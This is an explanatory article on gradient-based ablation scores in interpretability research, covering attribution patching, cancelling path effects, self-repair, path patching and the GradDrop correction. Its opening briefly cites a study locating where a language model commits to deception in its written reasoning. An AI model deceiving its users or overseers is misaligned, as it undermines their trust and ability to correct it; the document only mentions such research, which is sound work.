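# Cancelling effects and self-repair as limits of gradient-based ablation scores

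## Ablation effects and how a gradient estimates them

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour. One of its basic experiments is ablation, in which a researcher removes or replaces the output of one part of the network, runs the rest, and measures how much the final output changes. If a language model stops naming the right country for a city when a certain part is ablated, that part was presumably involved in naming the country. Large models have too many parts to ablate one by one, so researchers often estimate all the effects at once from a gradient, which gives the slope of the output with respect to every number inside the network.

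Researchers use these estimates to choose which parts of a network to examine more closely. *The Point of No Return* (2026), a study of where in its written reasoning a language model commits to deception, uses them to rank the model's attention heads. Researchers usually stop investigating a part whose score is near zero, but such a score can mislead in two ways. The part's effects along different routes through the network can cancel in the gradient. Later parts of the network can also compensate for a real ablation, so that even an exact measurement of its effect is small.

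### The residual stream

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one long vector for each token position. This vector is the residual stream. Every layer reads the stream and adds its own output to it. Attention layers consist of attention heads, which move information from earlier positions to later ones. MLP layers consist of neurons and work on each position separately. For a single position, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write the stream after layer $l$ as

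$$z^l = z^{l-1} + a^l + m^l,$$

where $a^l$ is the output of the attention layer and $m^l$ that of the MLP layer. Unrolled over all layers, the final stream is just the embedding of the token plus the sum of everything that any layer has added. A last matrix, the unembedding, turns this sum into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the logits determine the probabilities of the next token.

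A component is any part of the model whose output a researcher can replace, such as a layer, an attention head or a neuron. Since the residual stream is a sum, removing one term is easy. But every later layer then receives a different stream and may change its own output, which causes most of the problems with ablation scores.

### Replacing a component's output

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros. This is simple but somewhat arbitrary, since nothing in training makes zero a neutral value for a component, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out. If a head writes nearly the same vector on every input, later layers may depend on that vector as a constant, and deleting it can disrupt them for reasons unrelated to the task. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) gives this explanation for why the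 reduced model had to keep more components to perform well under zero ablation than under mean ablation.

Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a reference set of inputs. This keeps the constant part of the output and removes only the part that varies with the input. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, computed the average over 20,000 samples, separately for each token position. Mean ablation is gentler than zero ablation, sometimes too gentle to be useful. In *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, the researchers tried mean ablations that barely distinguished one group of heads from another. They used zero ablation instead, and treated a large effect only as evidence that the model needs the heads under complete removal.

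Resample ablation copies the component's activation from a run on another input, so the replacement is a value the network actually produces. However, this makes the measurement noisy, because the effect can vary considerably from one replacement to another. McGrath and colleagues therefore drew replacements from 15 alternative prompts for each ablation.

Activation patching is resample ablation with a carefully chosen other input. The researcher writes a clean prompt, on which the behaviour occurs, and a corrupted prompt that differs in one detail. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) paired a prompt that gives Barcelona as the city and asks for the country with the same prompt about Beijing. Both call for the name of a country in the same format, so whatever computation handles the format is much the same in both runs, and a patch mostly changes what depends on the city. The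 researcher runs both prompts and stores the activations, then runs the clean prompt again with one component's activation replaced by its value from the corrupted run. All later layers recompute, and the researcher measures the result with a metric such as the log-probability of "Spain", or the logit of "Spain" minus the logit of "China".

The component's contribution is the metric on the clean run minus the metric after the ablation:

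$$C = M_{\text{clean}} - M_{\text{ablated}}.$$

A component scores above zero if it helps the right answer and below zero if it works against it. *Thinking Sparks!* also subtracts the ablated value from the clean one, while McGrath and colleagues do the reverse. Kramár and colleagues do the reverse too, but their metric is a loss, for which lower is better, so their sign matches the one here before they take the absolute value. All signs below follow clean minus ablated, whatever the source.

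Patching can also copy activations from the clean run into the corrupted one. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call this denoising, and call the corrupted-into-clean direction noising. Noising finds components that the behaviour needs, while denoising finds components that are enough to restore it. These can be completely different. Suppose either of two heads can produce the behaviour alone. Noising one of them changes nothing, because the other still works, yet denoising either one fully restores the behaviour. If the behaviour requires both heads, noising either one destroys it, and denoising either one has no effect. The contribution defined above is a noising measure, so it also misses redundant components.

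### The gradient estimate and its cost

Write $a$ for a component's activation on the clean prompt and $a'$ for its activation on the corrupted prompt. Let $M(a)$ be the metric as a function of this one activation, with the clean prompt fixed and all later layers free to respond. A first-order Taylor expansion around the clean run gives

$$M(a') \approx M(a) + (a' - a)\cdot \nabla M(a),$$

and therefore

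$$C = M(a) - M(a') \approx (a - a')\cdot \nabla M(a).$$

Attribution patching (AtP) multiplies the gradient by the difference between the two activations, coordinate by coordinate, and adds up the results. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* introduced it in the denoising direction, with the gradient taken on the corrupted run. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) wrote out the expansion on the clean run, as here.

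The gradient method is attractive because it takes far less compute than real patching. Two forward passes supply $a$ and $a'$ for every component, one backward pass supplies the gradient with respect to every activation, and the remaining arithmetic is negligible. Real patching takes a separate forward pass for each component on each pair of prompts. Nanda calculated that patching every attention head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, would take 120,000 forward passes. The gradient method takes the equivalent of about four, because a backward pass uses roughly as much compute as two forward passes, so real patching takes about 30,000 times as much compute. Patching neurons takes even more. Kramár and colleagues count each neuron at each position as a separate node, which gives 2.7 billion neuron nodes for a 1,024-token prompt in Google DeepMind's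 Chinchilla 70B. Patching them all would take 2.7 billion forward passes for a single pair of prompts.

The gradient estimate is less accurate than a real patch because it uses the slope at one point to predict the effect of the whole step from $a$ to $a'$. Nanda compared the estimates with real patches in GPT-2 Small. They agreed well for the outputs of heads and of most layers, but poorly for the first MLP layer and for patches of the entire residual stream. This is consistent with a linear approximation being good for small steps, since one head's output is a small part of the stream. The choice of metric can also ruin the estimate. Syed and colleagues point out that a metric measuring the distance between the ablated and clean outputs, usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence, has its minimum at the clean run, so its gradient there is zero and every score is zero.

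Agreement between gradient estimates and real effects varies widely, so a good match in one model is weak evidence of a good match in another. Syed and colleagues scored connections between components, rather than the components themselves, in a small model that completes documentation for Python code. The estimates fit the real effects weakly ($R^2 = 0.27$) and were about twice as large. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, looked at the five components with the largest real effects in each of fourteen combinations of model and task. The average error of the gradient score ran from 7% to 69% of the range of real effects. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared gradient estimates with real patching in models that control robots. The two correlated at 0.946 in GR00T N1.7, but in π0.5 the largest positive gradient estimate was for directional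 perturbations, where real patching gave a negative effect.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

A component's contribution includes both what it adds to the output directly and what it causes later components to add. Consider a toy network whose residual stream is a single number that starts at 1. Component A adds 2, then component B reads the resulting 3 and adds half of it, so the output is 4.5. Zero-ablating A lowers the output by 3 if B is free to respond, but only by 2 if B is held at its clean value of 1.5.

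| Run | Start | A adds | B adds | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| A ablated, B responds | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| A ablated, B held at its clean value | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

The total effect of A is its contribution when everything later can respond: 4.5 − 1.5 = 3. The direct effect is its contribution when every later component keeps its clean value: 4.5 − 2.5 = 2. The indirect effect is the remainder, 1, and it equals the drop in B's output. (McGrath and colleagues define the indirect effect through a separate intervention, which leaves the component alone and gives the later ones their ablation values. Defining it as total minus direct guarantees that the parts add up.)

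The gradient estimates the total effect. A small increase in A's output raises the final sum by 1.5 times as much, with 1 coming directly through the stream and 0.5 through B. Multiplying this slope of 1.5 by the activation difference of 2 gives 3, which is exactly the total effect because the network is linear.

Suppose instead that B adds a quarter of the square of its input. On the clean run it adds 2.25 and the output is 5.25. With A ablated it adds 0.25 and the output is 1.25, so the total effect is 4, of which 2 is still direct. The slope at the clean run is now 1 for the direct route plus 1.5 for the route through B. Multiplying their sum by 2 gives an estimate of 5. The direct part of the estimate is still exact, so the whole error of 1 comes from the route through B. In both versions B reinforces A. A component that opposed A would make the indirect effect negative, and the summed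 slope could be close to zero.

A real transformer computes the next-token logits from the stream at the final position only. A neuron that fires on "Barcelona" adds its output to the stream at that token's position, and only an attention head in a later layer can carry that information to the final position. Calculating a direct effect means holding that head at its clean value, so components at earlier positions have a direct effect of exactly zero on the next token, however much the answer depends on them.

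At the final position, the direct effect is easy to read off. Before the unembedding, the model divides the final stream by its overall size $\sigma$ (the root mean square of its entries) and rescales it with a learned matrix $G$. An ablation would change $\sigma$ a little, and with it the weight of every other term in the sum. If one fixes $\sigma$ at its clean value, the logits become a plain sum over components, and the direct effect on the logit of token $i$ is

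$$D = \left[\frac{a - a'}{\sigma}\, G\, W_U\right]_i,$$

where $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. Under zero ablation $a'$ vanishes, and $D$ is simply what comes out when one sends the component's own output through the unembedding. McGrath and colleagues measure direct effects this way, after subtracting the average logit over the vocabulary. It is strictly an approximation, because of the fixed $\sigma$, but it takes no additional forward pass. As Kramár and colleagues note, nobody needs a gradient method to find direct effects. The limitation is that components which matter only through other components, like the "Barcelona" neuron, never show up.

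### Why false negatives matter more than false positives

Few researchers treat the gradient ranking as the final answer. Nanda proposed it as a search heuristic, with the highest-scoring components then checked by real patching. Kramár and colleagues call this second step verification and work down the list in order of absolute score. A false positive, an unimportant component with a high score, wastes only one forward pass, because the real patch reveals the error. A false negative, a component with a large total effect and a low score, ranks too low to be patched. The only sure way to find it is to patch everything, which is the computation the gradient was supposed to avoid. Verifying the top thousand of Chinchilla's 2.7 billion neuron nodes leaves more than 99.9999% of them unpatched.

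Zhang and Wang give an example from GPT-2, where the task is to complete sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" with the name that occurs only once. Actual patching ranks head 11 in layer 4 (counting both from zero) 7th among all heads. The gradient score understates its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranks it 27th, so a researcher who verified only the top twenty heads by gradient score would have missed it.

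How common such misses are depends on the setting. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found that four components carried 80% of the gradient's error in a GPT-2 example, so a few bad estimates can matter more than many small errors. They also tested plain verification on the MLP neurons of Google's Gemma-2-9B. Reducing the overall error to 1% of the summed effects took 32 real patches per layer for a subject–verb agreement task, but 5,664 for factual completion. Verification with a far smaller budget still found nearly all of the ten largest effects. Much of the remaining error there was presumably spread over many small effects, which matters more to someone who needs accurate sizes than to someone looking for the main components.

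Running the ablation shows whether a gradient score near zero is accurate, but even an exact measurement of the ablation's effect cannot show what the component does when nobody intervenes on the model. Kramár and colleagues, who take activation patching as their ground truth, concede that it gives a component less weight when later components shift to compensate for its loss. Such a component is not a false negative in the sense used here, since its total effect is small and a low gradient score is correct. Yet its direct effect on the clean run may be large. In Chinchilla 7B, McGrath and colleagues found that direct and total effects disagree in most layers.

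## When effects along different paths cancel

When later layers cancel most of a component's direct effect, its total effect is a small difference between two large numbers. The gradient score can then be badly wrong even if it estimates each number fairly well.

### The gradient as a sum over paths

Suppose a component's output changes by a small vector $\delta$. The residual stream carries $\delta$ forward unchanged, and each later layer adds its own response. To first order the response is $J\delta$, where $J$ is the layer's Jacobian, the matrix of slopes of its output with respect to its input. With two later layers, the change in the final stream is

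$$\delta + J_1\delta + J_2\delta + J_2J_1\delta.$$

The four terms are four routes to the output: past both layers, through layer 1 only, through layer 2 only, and through layer 1 and then layer 2. Kramár and colleagues label each path by the set $s$ of later layers it passes through, so the empty set is the direct path. The gradient, and with it the attribution score $\hat C$, is a sum over all such sets:

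$$\nabla M(a) = \sum_{s} \nabla M_s(a), \qquad \hat C = \sum_{s} \hat C_s, \qquad \hat C_s = (a - a')\cdot\nabla M_s(a).$$

A component with $n$ layers after it has $2^n$ paths, so one in the first of GPT-2 Small's twelve layers has 2,048. One backward pass adds up the terms for all the paths without computing any of them separately, so a score near zero could come from 2,048 small terms or from a few large ones with opposite signs.

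This decomposition of the gradient is exact by the chain rule, but the error from using one slope for the whole step differs between paths. The direct path passes through only the final normalisation and the metric, so its estimate is usually close. The other paths pass through neuron activation functions and the attention softmax, whose slopes can change over the step.

### How a small error erases a score

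Suppose a component has a direct effect of 1.00 and an indirect effect of −0.90, so ablating it lowers the metric by 0.10. If the linear estimate gets the direct effect right but overstates the indirect effect by 10%, at −0.99, the gradient score is 0.01, a tenth of the true total effect.

A very mild nonlinearity can produce these numbers. Let $x$ be the component's output, which goes from 1 to 0 under ablation, and let a later component output $-(0.81x + 0.09x^2)$. Ablation changes the later component's output from −0.90 to 0, so the true indirect effect is −0.90. But the slope at $x = 1$ is −0.99, and the gradient method applies that slope to the whole step, so it estimates an effect of −0.99.

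In general, let $D$ be the direct effect, $I$ the indirect effect and $\varepsilon$ the relative error in the estimate of $I$. If the direct part is accurate, then

$$\hat C = D + (1+\varepsilon)I = C + \varepsilon I.$$

The error in the score is proportional to the indirect effect, however small the total effect is. Here $I$ is nine times as large as $C$, so each 1% of error in the indirect effect becomes a 9% error in the score.

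| Error in the indirect estimate | Estimated indirect effect | Gradient score | True total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% too small | −0.81 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| None | −0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10% too large | −0.99 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 11.1% too large | −1.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| 20% too large | −1.08 | −0.08 | 0.10 |

Most errors do not hide the component. An indirect estimate that is 10% too small nearly doubles the score, and one that is 20% too large gives the wrong sign but about the right size, which is enough for a ranking by absolute value. Only overestimates between 10% and about 12% shrink the score to a tenth of the true value or less. For this reason, Kramár and colleagues call these false negatives "brittle". They require strong cancellation, an error of about the right size and sign, and a remaining total effect that is large compared with other components' effects, since otherwise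 a low rank would be correct.

In a linear model, cancellation causes no error in the score. If the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −1.00, the score is zero, and ablating the component leaves the output unchanged. If the indirect effect were −0.90, the score would correctly be 0.10.

An accurate score can be near zero because strong effects along different paths cancel. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, studied a small network that classifies handwritten digits. One of its neurons was very active on images of the digit 3 but contributed little to the score for "3". They split its contribution over all 16,384 paths from the neuron to that score. The positive and negative contributions nearly cancelled, although they were about as strong as those to the scores for "8" and "9", where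 the neuron's net effect was large. Their method averages slopes over the whole step from a baseline input to the actual one, and its path contributions add up exactly to the change in output, so the small net contribution is not due to an unrepresentative slope at one point.

### Where opposite effects meet

In the cases so far, a component's effect along the direct path opposes its effects along the other paths. The component writes towards the right answer, which causes a later layer to write against it. Erasure, where a later component partly undoes an earlier one's output, is one source of these negative paths.

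A component at an earlier token position has no direct effect on the next token, but its effects along two indirect paths can still cancel. Liu and colleagues mention that GPT-2 Small contains heads that copy the correct name to the output and other heads that suppress whichever token the model is about to predict. An early component that supplied the name to both kinds of head would have a positive effect along one path and a negative effect along the other. Comparing the component's direct and total effects would not reveal these opposing effects.

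Two heads in the same layer can also have opposite effects. A decomposition by layers assigns both heads to the same path, so their effects largely cancel within a single term of the sum. GradDrop, a correction that removes one layer's gradient at a time, removes both heads together and so cannot separate them either. Separating them would require treating each head as its own step in a path. Edge attribution does something similar by scoring each connection between two components separately. Kramár and colleagues leave GradDrop out of the version of their method they recommend for connections, partly because the separate scores can already reveal effects that cancel.

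Effects can also cancel across prompts, independently of paths. Suppose a head raises the metric by 1 on half the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other half. Its average effect is zero, although it matters on every prompt. Kramár and colleagues found that such cancellation was common across 120 prompt pairs from a task of completing a sentence with the right name. They therefore take the absolute value of the gradient score on each prompt pair before averaging. They define the true contribution as the absolute value of the average effect, so their estimate deliberately errs on the high side. The head in this example would be a false positive, with a score of 1 and a true contribution of 0.

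Whether cancellation across prompts is a problem depends on the research question. In *Localizing Model Behavior With Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) describe a case where it is useful. If half the prompts ask which of two animals is bigger and the other half ask which is smaller, a component that favours common words helps on one half and hurts on the other. Averaging the signed effects cancels that component's contribution, and what remains is more likely to concern facts about animals. They also warn that a simplified model that does better than the original on some inputs and worse on others can look more accurate on average than it is.

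Averaging over prompts also makes cancellation between paths less harmful, provided the absolute value is taken before averaging. The error in the indirect estimate varies from prompt to prompt, and it is unlikely to fall in the narrow damaging range on all of them. Kramár and colleagues observed that this failure depends on the prompt pair and that correcting for it helped less on distributions of prompts than on single pairs.

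### The evidence from Pythia-12B

Kramár and colleagues checked whether cancellation explained real false negatives by computing each component's direct-effect ratio, the size of its direct effect divided by the size of its total effect. This ratio is 10 in the worked example above. They used neurons in Pythia-12B, an open language model with 12 billion parameters, and the prompt pair about Barcelona and Beijing. The three most prominent false negatives that GradDrop corrected had ratios of 5.35, 12.2 and 0. The median ratio was 0.77 among neurons that have a direct effect, and 0 among all neurons.

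Because the ratio ignores signs, a value of 12.2 means that indirect effects either offset all but about 8% of the direct effect or exceeded it by about 8%. An error of 8 or 9% in the indirect estimate would be enough to bring the score to zero. For the neuron with a ratio of 5.35, the error would have to be roughly 16 to 23%. Errors of this size are quite plausible, so both neurons fit the explanation well.

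The neuron with a ratio of 0 has no direct effect to cancel its indirect effects, presumably because it sits before the final token. Its effects along two indirect paths may have cancelled each other instead. That would explain why removing a layer's gradient improved the neuron's score, but we can't confirm it from the ratio.

Three neurons from one prompt pair in one model are weak evidence, especially since the researchers picked them because they improved under GradDrop. A median also does not show how unusual a ratio of 5 or 12 is. If thousands of neurons with such ratios had accurate scores, strong cancellation would be a poor predictor of false negatives, as the narrow range of damaging errors would suggest. A better test would compare false-negative rates for neurons with high and low ratios but similar total effects.

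Saturation, like cancellation, can cause gradient false negatives. A function can be flat at the clean activation and steep further along, as when a head already puts nearly all its attention on one token. The gradient is then close to zero even though the full step has a large effect. For the attention components of Pythia-12B on the same prompt pair, correcting for saturation accounted for most of the improvement.

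### How common opposing contributions are

Effects along different paths can cancel only if some components push against others, and *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) found a great deal of such opposition in eighteen language models. Oskin measured how much each neuron and each channel of an attention head adds directly to the logit of the predicted token. The contributions that lowered this logit summed to a median of seven times the net contribution, so for every eight units pushing the token up, seven pushed it down. In a model of GPT-2 Small's size that Oskin trained, they summed to twenty times the net. The 53 largest positive contributions in that model added up to 90% of the net, but it took 23,971 contributions to reach 90% of the sum of absolute values.

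These figures compare the contributions of different components at the output, but a gradient score goes wrong when different paths from the same component cancel. The figures make such cancellation plausible, since a component that feeds many later ones will probably feed some that push the predicted token up and some that push it down, but they do not measure it. Oskin also argues that the opposing contributions are not a rival computation, because they are spread thinly over very many components and push a close runner-up to the predicted token down no more than any other token.

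*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence of negative paths. Patrawala and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between what consecutive layers add to the residual stream. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The average was about −0.2 in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, but GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show the pattern. To test whether one layer was responding to the other, they multiplied a layer's output by factors from 0 to 2 before passing it to the next layer. The next layer's opposition grew almost linearly with the factor.

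So a layer's effect through its successor is often negative. Because the relationship is nearly linear, its slope barely changes over the step, which suggests that a gradient would estimate this effect fairly well. This is only indirect evidence about attribution scores, since the experiment measured the direction of the next layer's output and not its effect on a prediction.

Patrawala and colleagues suggest that each layer adds several candidate features and the next removes the wrong ones, though they did not test this. Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026) tested it in *Closed Gates Leak* and found a more mundane explanation for most of the effect. In the six models with the clearest opposition, they replaced the previous layer's output with a random vector of the same size. The level of opposition they saw with the random vector would account for 55% to 70% of the cancellation. Almost all of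 the rest was extra opposition to any typical output of the previous layer, regardless of the token. They traced most of it to neurons whose activation function dips slightly below zero when the neuron should be off. Many of these neurons write back a small negative multiple of what they read.

Cancellation is less worrying when it affects most components similarly. If later layers shrink nearly everything in the residual stream by a similar fraction, many total effects will be smaller than the direct ones, but their order will not change much. For one component's total effect to fall close to zero while others stay large, the cancellation has to be specific to that component.

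Such specific opposition exists. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied four models judging whether statements were true, and found one or two neurons in each that carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. They then examined 81 later neurons and other directions in the weights, and found that 52 reliably worked against these core neurons. They had selected the 81 because their weights visibly promoted or suppressed words for truth and falsehood, so 52 out of 81 is not a general rate. The opposition fell far short of cancelling the core neurons, since replacing the core neurons' values with those from the opposite statement still removed 53% to 57% of the effect.

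### Measuring single paths by intervention

A researcher who suspects cancellation can measure the suspected paths separately. Path patching does this by changing what one component passes to another while everything else keeps its clean value. *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization* (2025) sets out a version with three runs:

1. Run the model normally and store all activations.
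2. Replace the source component's output, hold all other inputs to the target component at their stored values, and record the target's new activation.
3. Run the model again with that activation in the target, let the later layers respond, and measure the output.

This isolates the connection from source to target, but it doesn't separate the paths from the target to the output. If the target feeds one later head that helps the answer and another that hurts it, the measurement again gives only the net effect.

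Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended path patching to any set of complete paths from input to output. They rewrite the network so that whenever several components read the same value, each gets its own copy, and they repeat this back to the input. The rewritten network computes the same function, but it has one copy of the input for every path. They can then feed a different prompt into the chosen paths and keep the original prompt on the rest.

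*Isolating Path Effects* (IPE), a method that Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, introduced, follows a single path without building this enormous network. It starts by removing the first component's output from the input of the second. It recomputes only the second component, takes the change in its output, applies that change to the input of the third, and so on to the logits:

$$\Delta m_a = -f_a(x_a), \qquad \Delta m_b = f_b(x_b + \Delta m_a) - f_b(x_b), \qquad \ldots$$

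$x$ is a component's input on the clean run, $f$ is the function it computes, and $\Delta m$ is the change in what it passes on. A second version replaces the component's output with its output on another prompt instead of removing it. In the worked example, removing the direct path lowers the metric by 1.00, and removing the indirect path raises it by 0.90. IPE does not use the slope of −0.99 because it recomputes the later component at its new input.

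Path effects measured in this way need not add up to the total effect. Suppose A outputs 1, B copies it, and C outputs the square of their sum, which is 4. Removing A's direct message to C leaves C with an input of 1, so its output falls by 3. Removing only the path through B also lowers it by 3. But ablating A removes both messages and lowers C's output by 4 rather than 6, because once one path is gone, removing the other lowers the output by only 1. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) splits the total effect into a pure direct effect, a pure indirect effect and an interaction between them, which here are 1, 1 and 2. Liu and colleagues instead point to the Shapley value, which averages a path's effect over all combinations of the other paths being present or absent. Here it is 2 for each path, so the two add up to 4. In the toy network they analysed, their own path contributions equalled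 these averages, while removing a path from the intact network gave different values.

The harder problem is deciding which paths to measure, since their number grows exponentially with depth. IPE searches backwards from the logits and extends a partial path only if its effect exceeds a threshold, on the assumption that extending a path never increases its effect. This assumption fails when effects cancel. If a positive and a negative path merge at a later component, that component's net effect may be too small to pass the threshold, in which case the search discards both paths.

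Brunello and colleagues tested how well IPE recovers known or useful circuits, not how it handles cancellation. On the name-completion task in GPT-2 Small, IPE found 97.5% of the components in a circuit that earlier researchers worked out by hand, but only 47.6% of the connections. On a public benchmark for the same task, the version of IPE that inserts outputs from another prompt scored 2.24, close to the 2.30 from actually patching connections. In the larger Qwen-2.5, it scored 0.35, against 0.28 for a random choice and 1.63 for the best method. Brunello and colleagues suspect their search covered too few paths in the deeper model.

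Liu and colleagues use a search that avoids discarding paths whose effects cancel. For each partial path, it computes an upper limit on the absolute contribution of any single completion, rather than the net effect of all completions, and it always explores the partial path with the highest limit next. The search ran on a laptop and found the strongest paths in a network with about $10^{28}$ paths. That network had twelve layers of 128 neurons and no attention, so it was far simpler than a language model.

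## GradDrop: removing one layer's gradient at a time

Opposing effects can make a component's gradient score misleadingly small only if they are added together. Kramár and colleagues introduced GradDrop to deal with this cancellation. It recomputes the score once per layer, each time leaving out every path through that layer. If the layer caused the cancellation, the score without it is large.

*Just Pick a Sign* (2020) uses the name GradDrop for an unrelated method, Gradient Sign Dropout, which trains networks on several tasks at once. That method measures how far the tasks' gradients agree in sign and masks some of them before they change the weights. The GradDrop in this section involves no training. It drops each layer exactly once rather than at random, although Kramár and colleagues describe it as dropout on the backward pass.

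### The procedure

For a model with $L$ layers and one pair of prompts, the steps are:

1. Run the model on the clean and the corrupted prompt and store each component's two activations, $a$ and $a'$.
2. Pick a layer $\ell$ and run a backward pass from the metric, but set the gradient to zero where it would enter that layer's output. The gradient that travels down the residual stream past the layer continues as usual.
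3. Multiply each component's gradient by $a - a'$, as in ordinary attribution patching. This gives every component a dropped score $\hat C_{-\ell}$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every layer.
5. For each component, add up the absolute values of its $L$ dropped scores and divide by $L-1$.

$$\hat C_{\text{GD}} = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left|\hat C_{-\ell}\right|, \qquad \hat C_{-\ell} = \sum_{s\,:\,\ell\notin s}\hat C_s.$$

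In the second formula, a dropped score is a sum over paths, where $s$ is the set of later layers that a path passes through. Dropping layer $\ell$ deletes every term whose path passes through $\ell$. With several prompt pairs, the researcher averages $\hat C_{\text{GD}}$ over them.

Setting the gradient to zero in step 2 is equivalent to holding the layer's output at its clean value. A gradient measures how the metric responds to a small change in an activation. Normally, part of that response comes through layer $\ell$, because the change alters the layer's input and therefore its output. Fixing the output removes this part, so the gradient through the layer is zero. The fixed value is the one the layer already produces on the clean run, so no activation changes and one stored forward pass is enough for all $L$ backward passes. GradDrop holds one layer fixed at a time and lets the others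 respond, whereas the direct effect holds all later layers fixed at once.

The divisor is $L-1$ because one of the $L$ dropped scores is always zero. Holding the output of the component's own layer fixed blocks all of the component's effects on the rest of the model, including its direct effect. The other $L-1$ scores each include the direct effect, so dividing by $L-1$ gives a component with only a direct effect its ordinary gradient score. Dividing by $L$ would shrink that score by a fifth in a five-layer model.

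### How the boost depends on depth

Suppose a five-layer model has a component in layer 1 with a direct effect of 1.00 and an effect of −0.95 through layer 3. The plain gradient score is 0.05.

| Layer dropped | Paths that remain | Dropped score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0 |
| 2 | Direct, through layer 3 | 0.05 |
| 3 | Direct | 1.00 |
| 4 | Direct, through layer 3 | 0.05 |
| 5 | Direct, through layer 3 | 0.05 |

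The dropped scores add up to 1.15, and dividing by 4 gives 0.29, almost six times the plain score.

Now put the same component in a model with 36 layers, the depth of Pythia-12B. Dropping layer 3 still gives 1.00 and dropping layer 1 still gives 0, but now 34 other layers each give 0.05. The total is 2.70, and dividing by 35 gives 0.077, only about half as much again as the plain score. In general, if a single layer carries the whole opposing effect and $D$ is the direct effect, then

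$$\hat C_{\text{GD}} = |\hat C| + \frac{|D| - |\hat C|}{L-1}.$$

The boost shrinks with depth because GradDrop averages the one informative score with a growing number of uninformative ones. The next table shows this example alongside the one from the previous section, where the direct effect was 1.00, the indirect effect estimated from the gradient was −0.99, and the true total effect was 0.10.

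| Layers | GradDrop score if the plain score is 0.05 | GradDrop score if the plain score is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| 12 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| 36 | 0.077 | 0.038 |
| 80 | 0.062 | 0.023 |

GradDrop helps most, proportionally, when the plain score is closest to zero. It effectively sets a minimum score of about $|D|/(L-1)$. Whether that minimum is high enough depends on how many other components score above it. At 36 layers, the component with a plain score of 0.01 rises almost fourfold, but it still ranks below any component that scores 0.05 without cancellation.

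The right-hand column also shows that GradDrop does not estimate the total effect. The true effect is 0.10 at every depth, and the match at twelve layers is a coincidence. GradDrop also discards the sign, so it can't distinguish components that help the answer from those that hurt it.

Taking the largest dropped score instead of the average would give 1.00 in the first example at any depth. However, it would also move every component with a strong but opposed direct effect up the ranking, including the many whose total effect really is small. Kramár and colleagues report results only for the average.

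The boost is the same whether the opposing effect comes from one layer or several, as long as each opposing path goes through only one layer. If ten layers each contribute −0.095 in the 36-layer model, dropping any one of them gives 0.145, and the GradDrop score is again 0.077. A path that runs through two layers in sequence produces a larger boost, because dropping either layer removes it. If the whole −0.95 ran along such a path, the score would be 0.10.

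### Three requirements and the arguments for them

Kramár and colleagues wanted the new score to meet three requirements. It should not be much smaller than the plain score, which would create new false negatives. It should not usually be much larger either, because a researcher can run only a limited number of real patches and may use them all on false positives before reaching an important component. And it should be clearly larger when a component suffers from cancellation.

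The argument that the score won't shrink much is that most components' effects depend on only a few later layers. If $k$ later layers matter, dropping any of the others (except the component's own) leaves the plain score unchanged, so

$$\hat C_{\text{GD}} \ge \frac{L-1-k}{L-1}\,|\hat C|.$$

If ten of 36 layers matter ($k = 10$), the component keeps at least 71% of its plain score. The guarantee weakens as $k$ grows, and it vanishes for a component in layer 1 that affects the output through every later layer. Scores shrink somewhat even in ordinary cases. If a component's whole effect runs along one chain of three layers, dropping any of the three gives a score of zero, so in a 36-layer model the component loses 3/35 of its score, or about 9%.

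For the limit on growth, let $T$ be the sum of the absolute values of all the path effects. No dropped score can be larger than $T$, so

$$\hat C_{\text{GD}} \le \frac{L-1-k}{L-1}\,|\hat C| + \frac{k}{L-1}\,T.$$

With 36 layers and $k = 10$ again, GradDrop could triple a score only if $T$ were at least eight times the net effect. Kramár and colleagues consider that much cancellation possible but generally unlikely. Oskin's measurements are a reason to be a little less confident that it is unlikely, because absolute contributions had a median of about fifteen times the net. However, those measurements concern contributions from different components rather than different paths from one component.

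The argument that the score grows under cancellation has a gap, which Kramár and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the plain score is close to zero although the direct effect is large. The indirect paths must then add up to roughly $-D$. For GradDrop to reveal this, dropping individual layers has to change the score substantially. Let $\alpha$ be the total size of those changes relative to the indirect effect:

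$$\alpha = \frac{\sum_{\ell}|\hat C - \hat C_{-\ell}|}{|\hat C - D|},$$

where the sum runs over the later layers. If every indirect path passes through only one layer, the changes add up exactly to the indirect effect, so $\alpha$ is at least 1. Longer paths remove that guarantee. A value of $\alpha$ far below 1 is, in their words, "possible but intuitively unlikely". If one accepts this, the rest is algebra:

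$$\hat C_{\text{GD}} \ge \frac{\alpha}{L-1}|D| + \frac{L-2k-1-\alpha}{L-1}|\hat C|.$$

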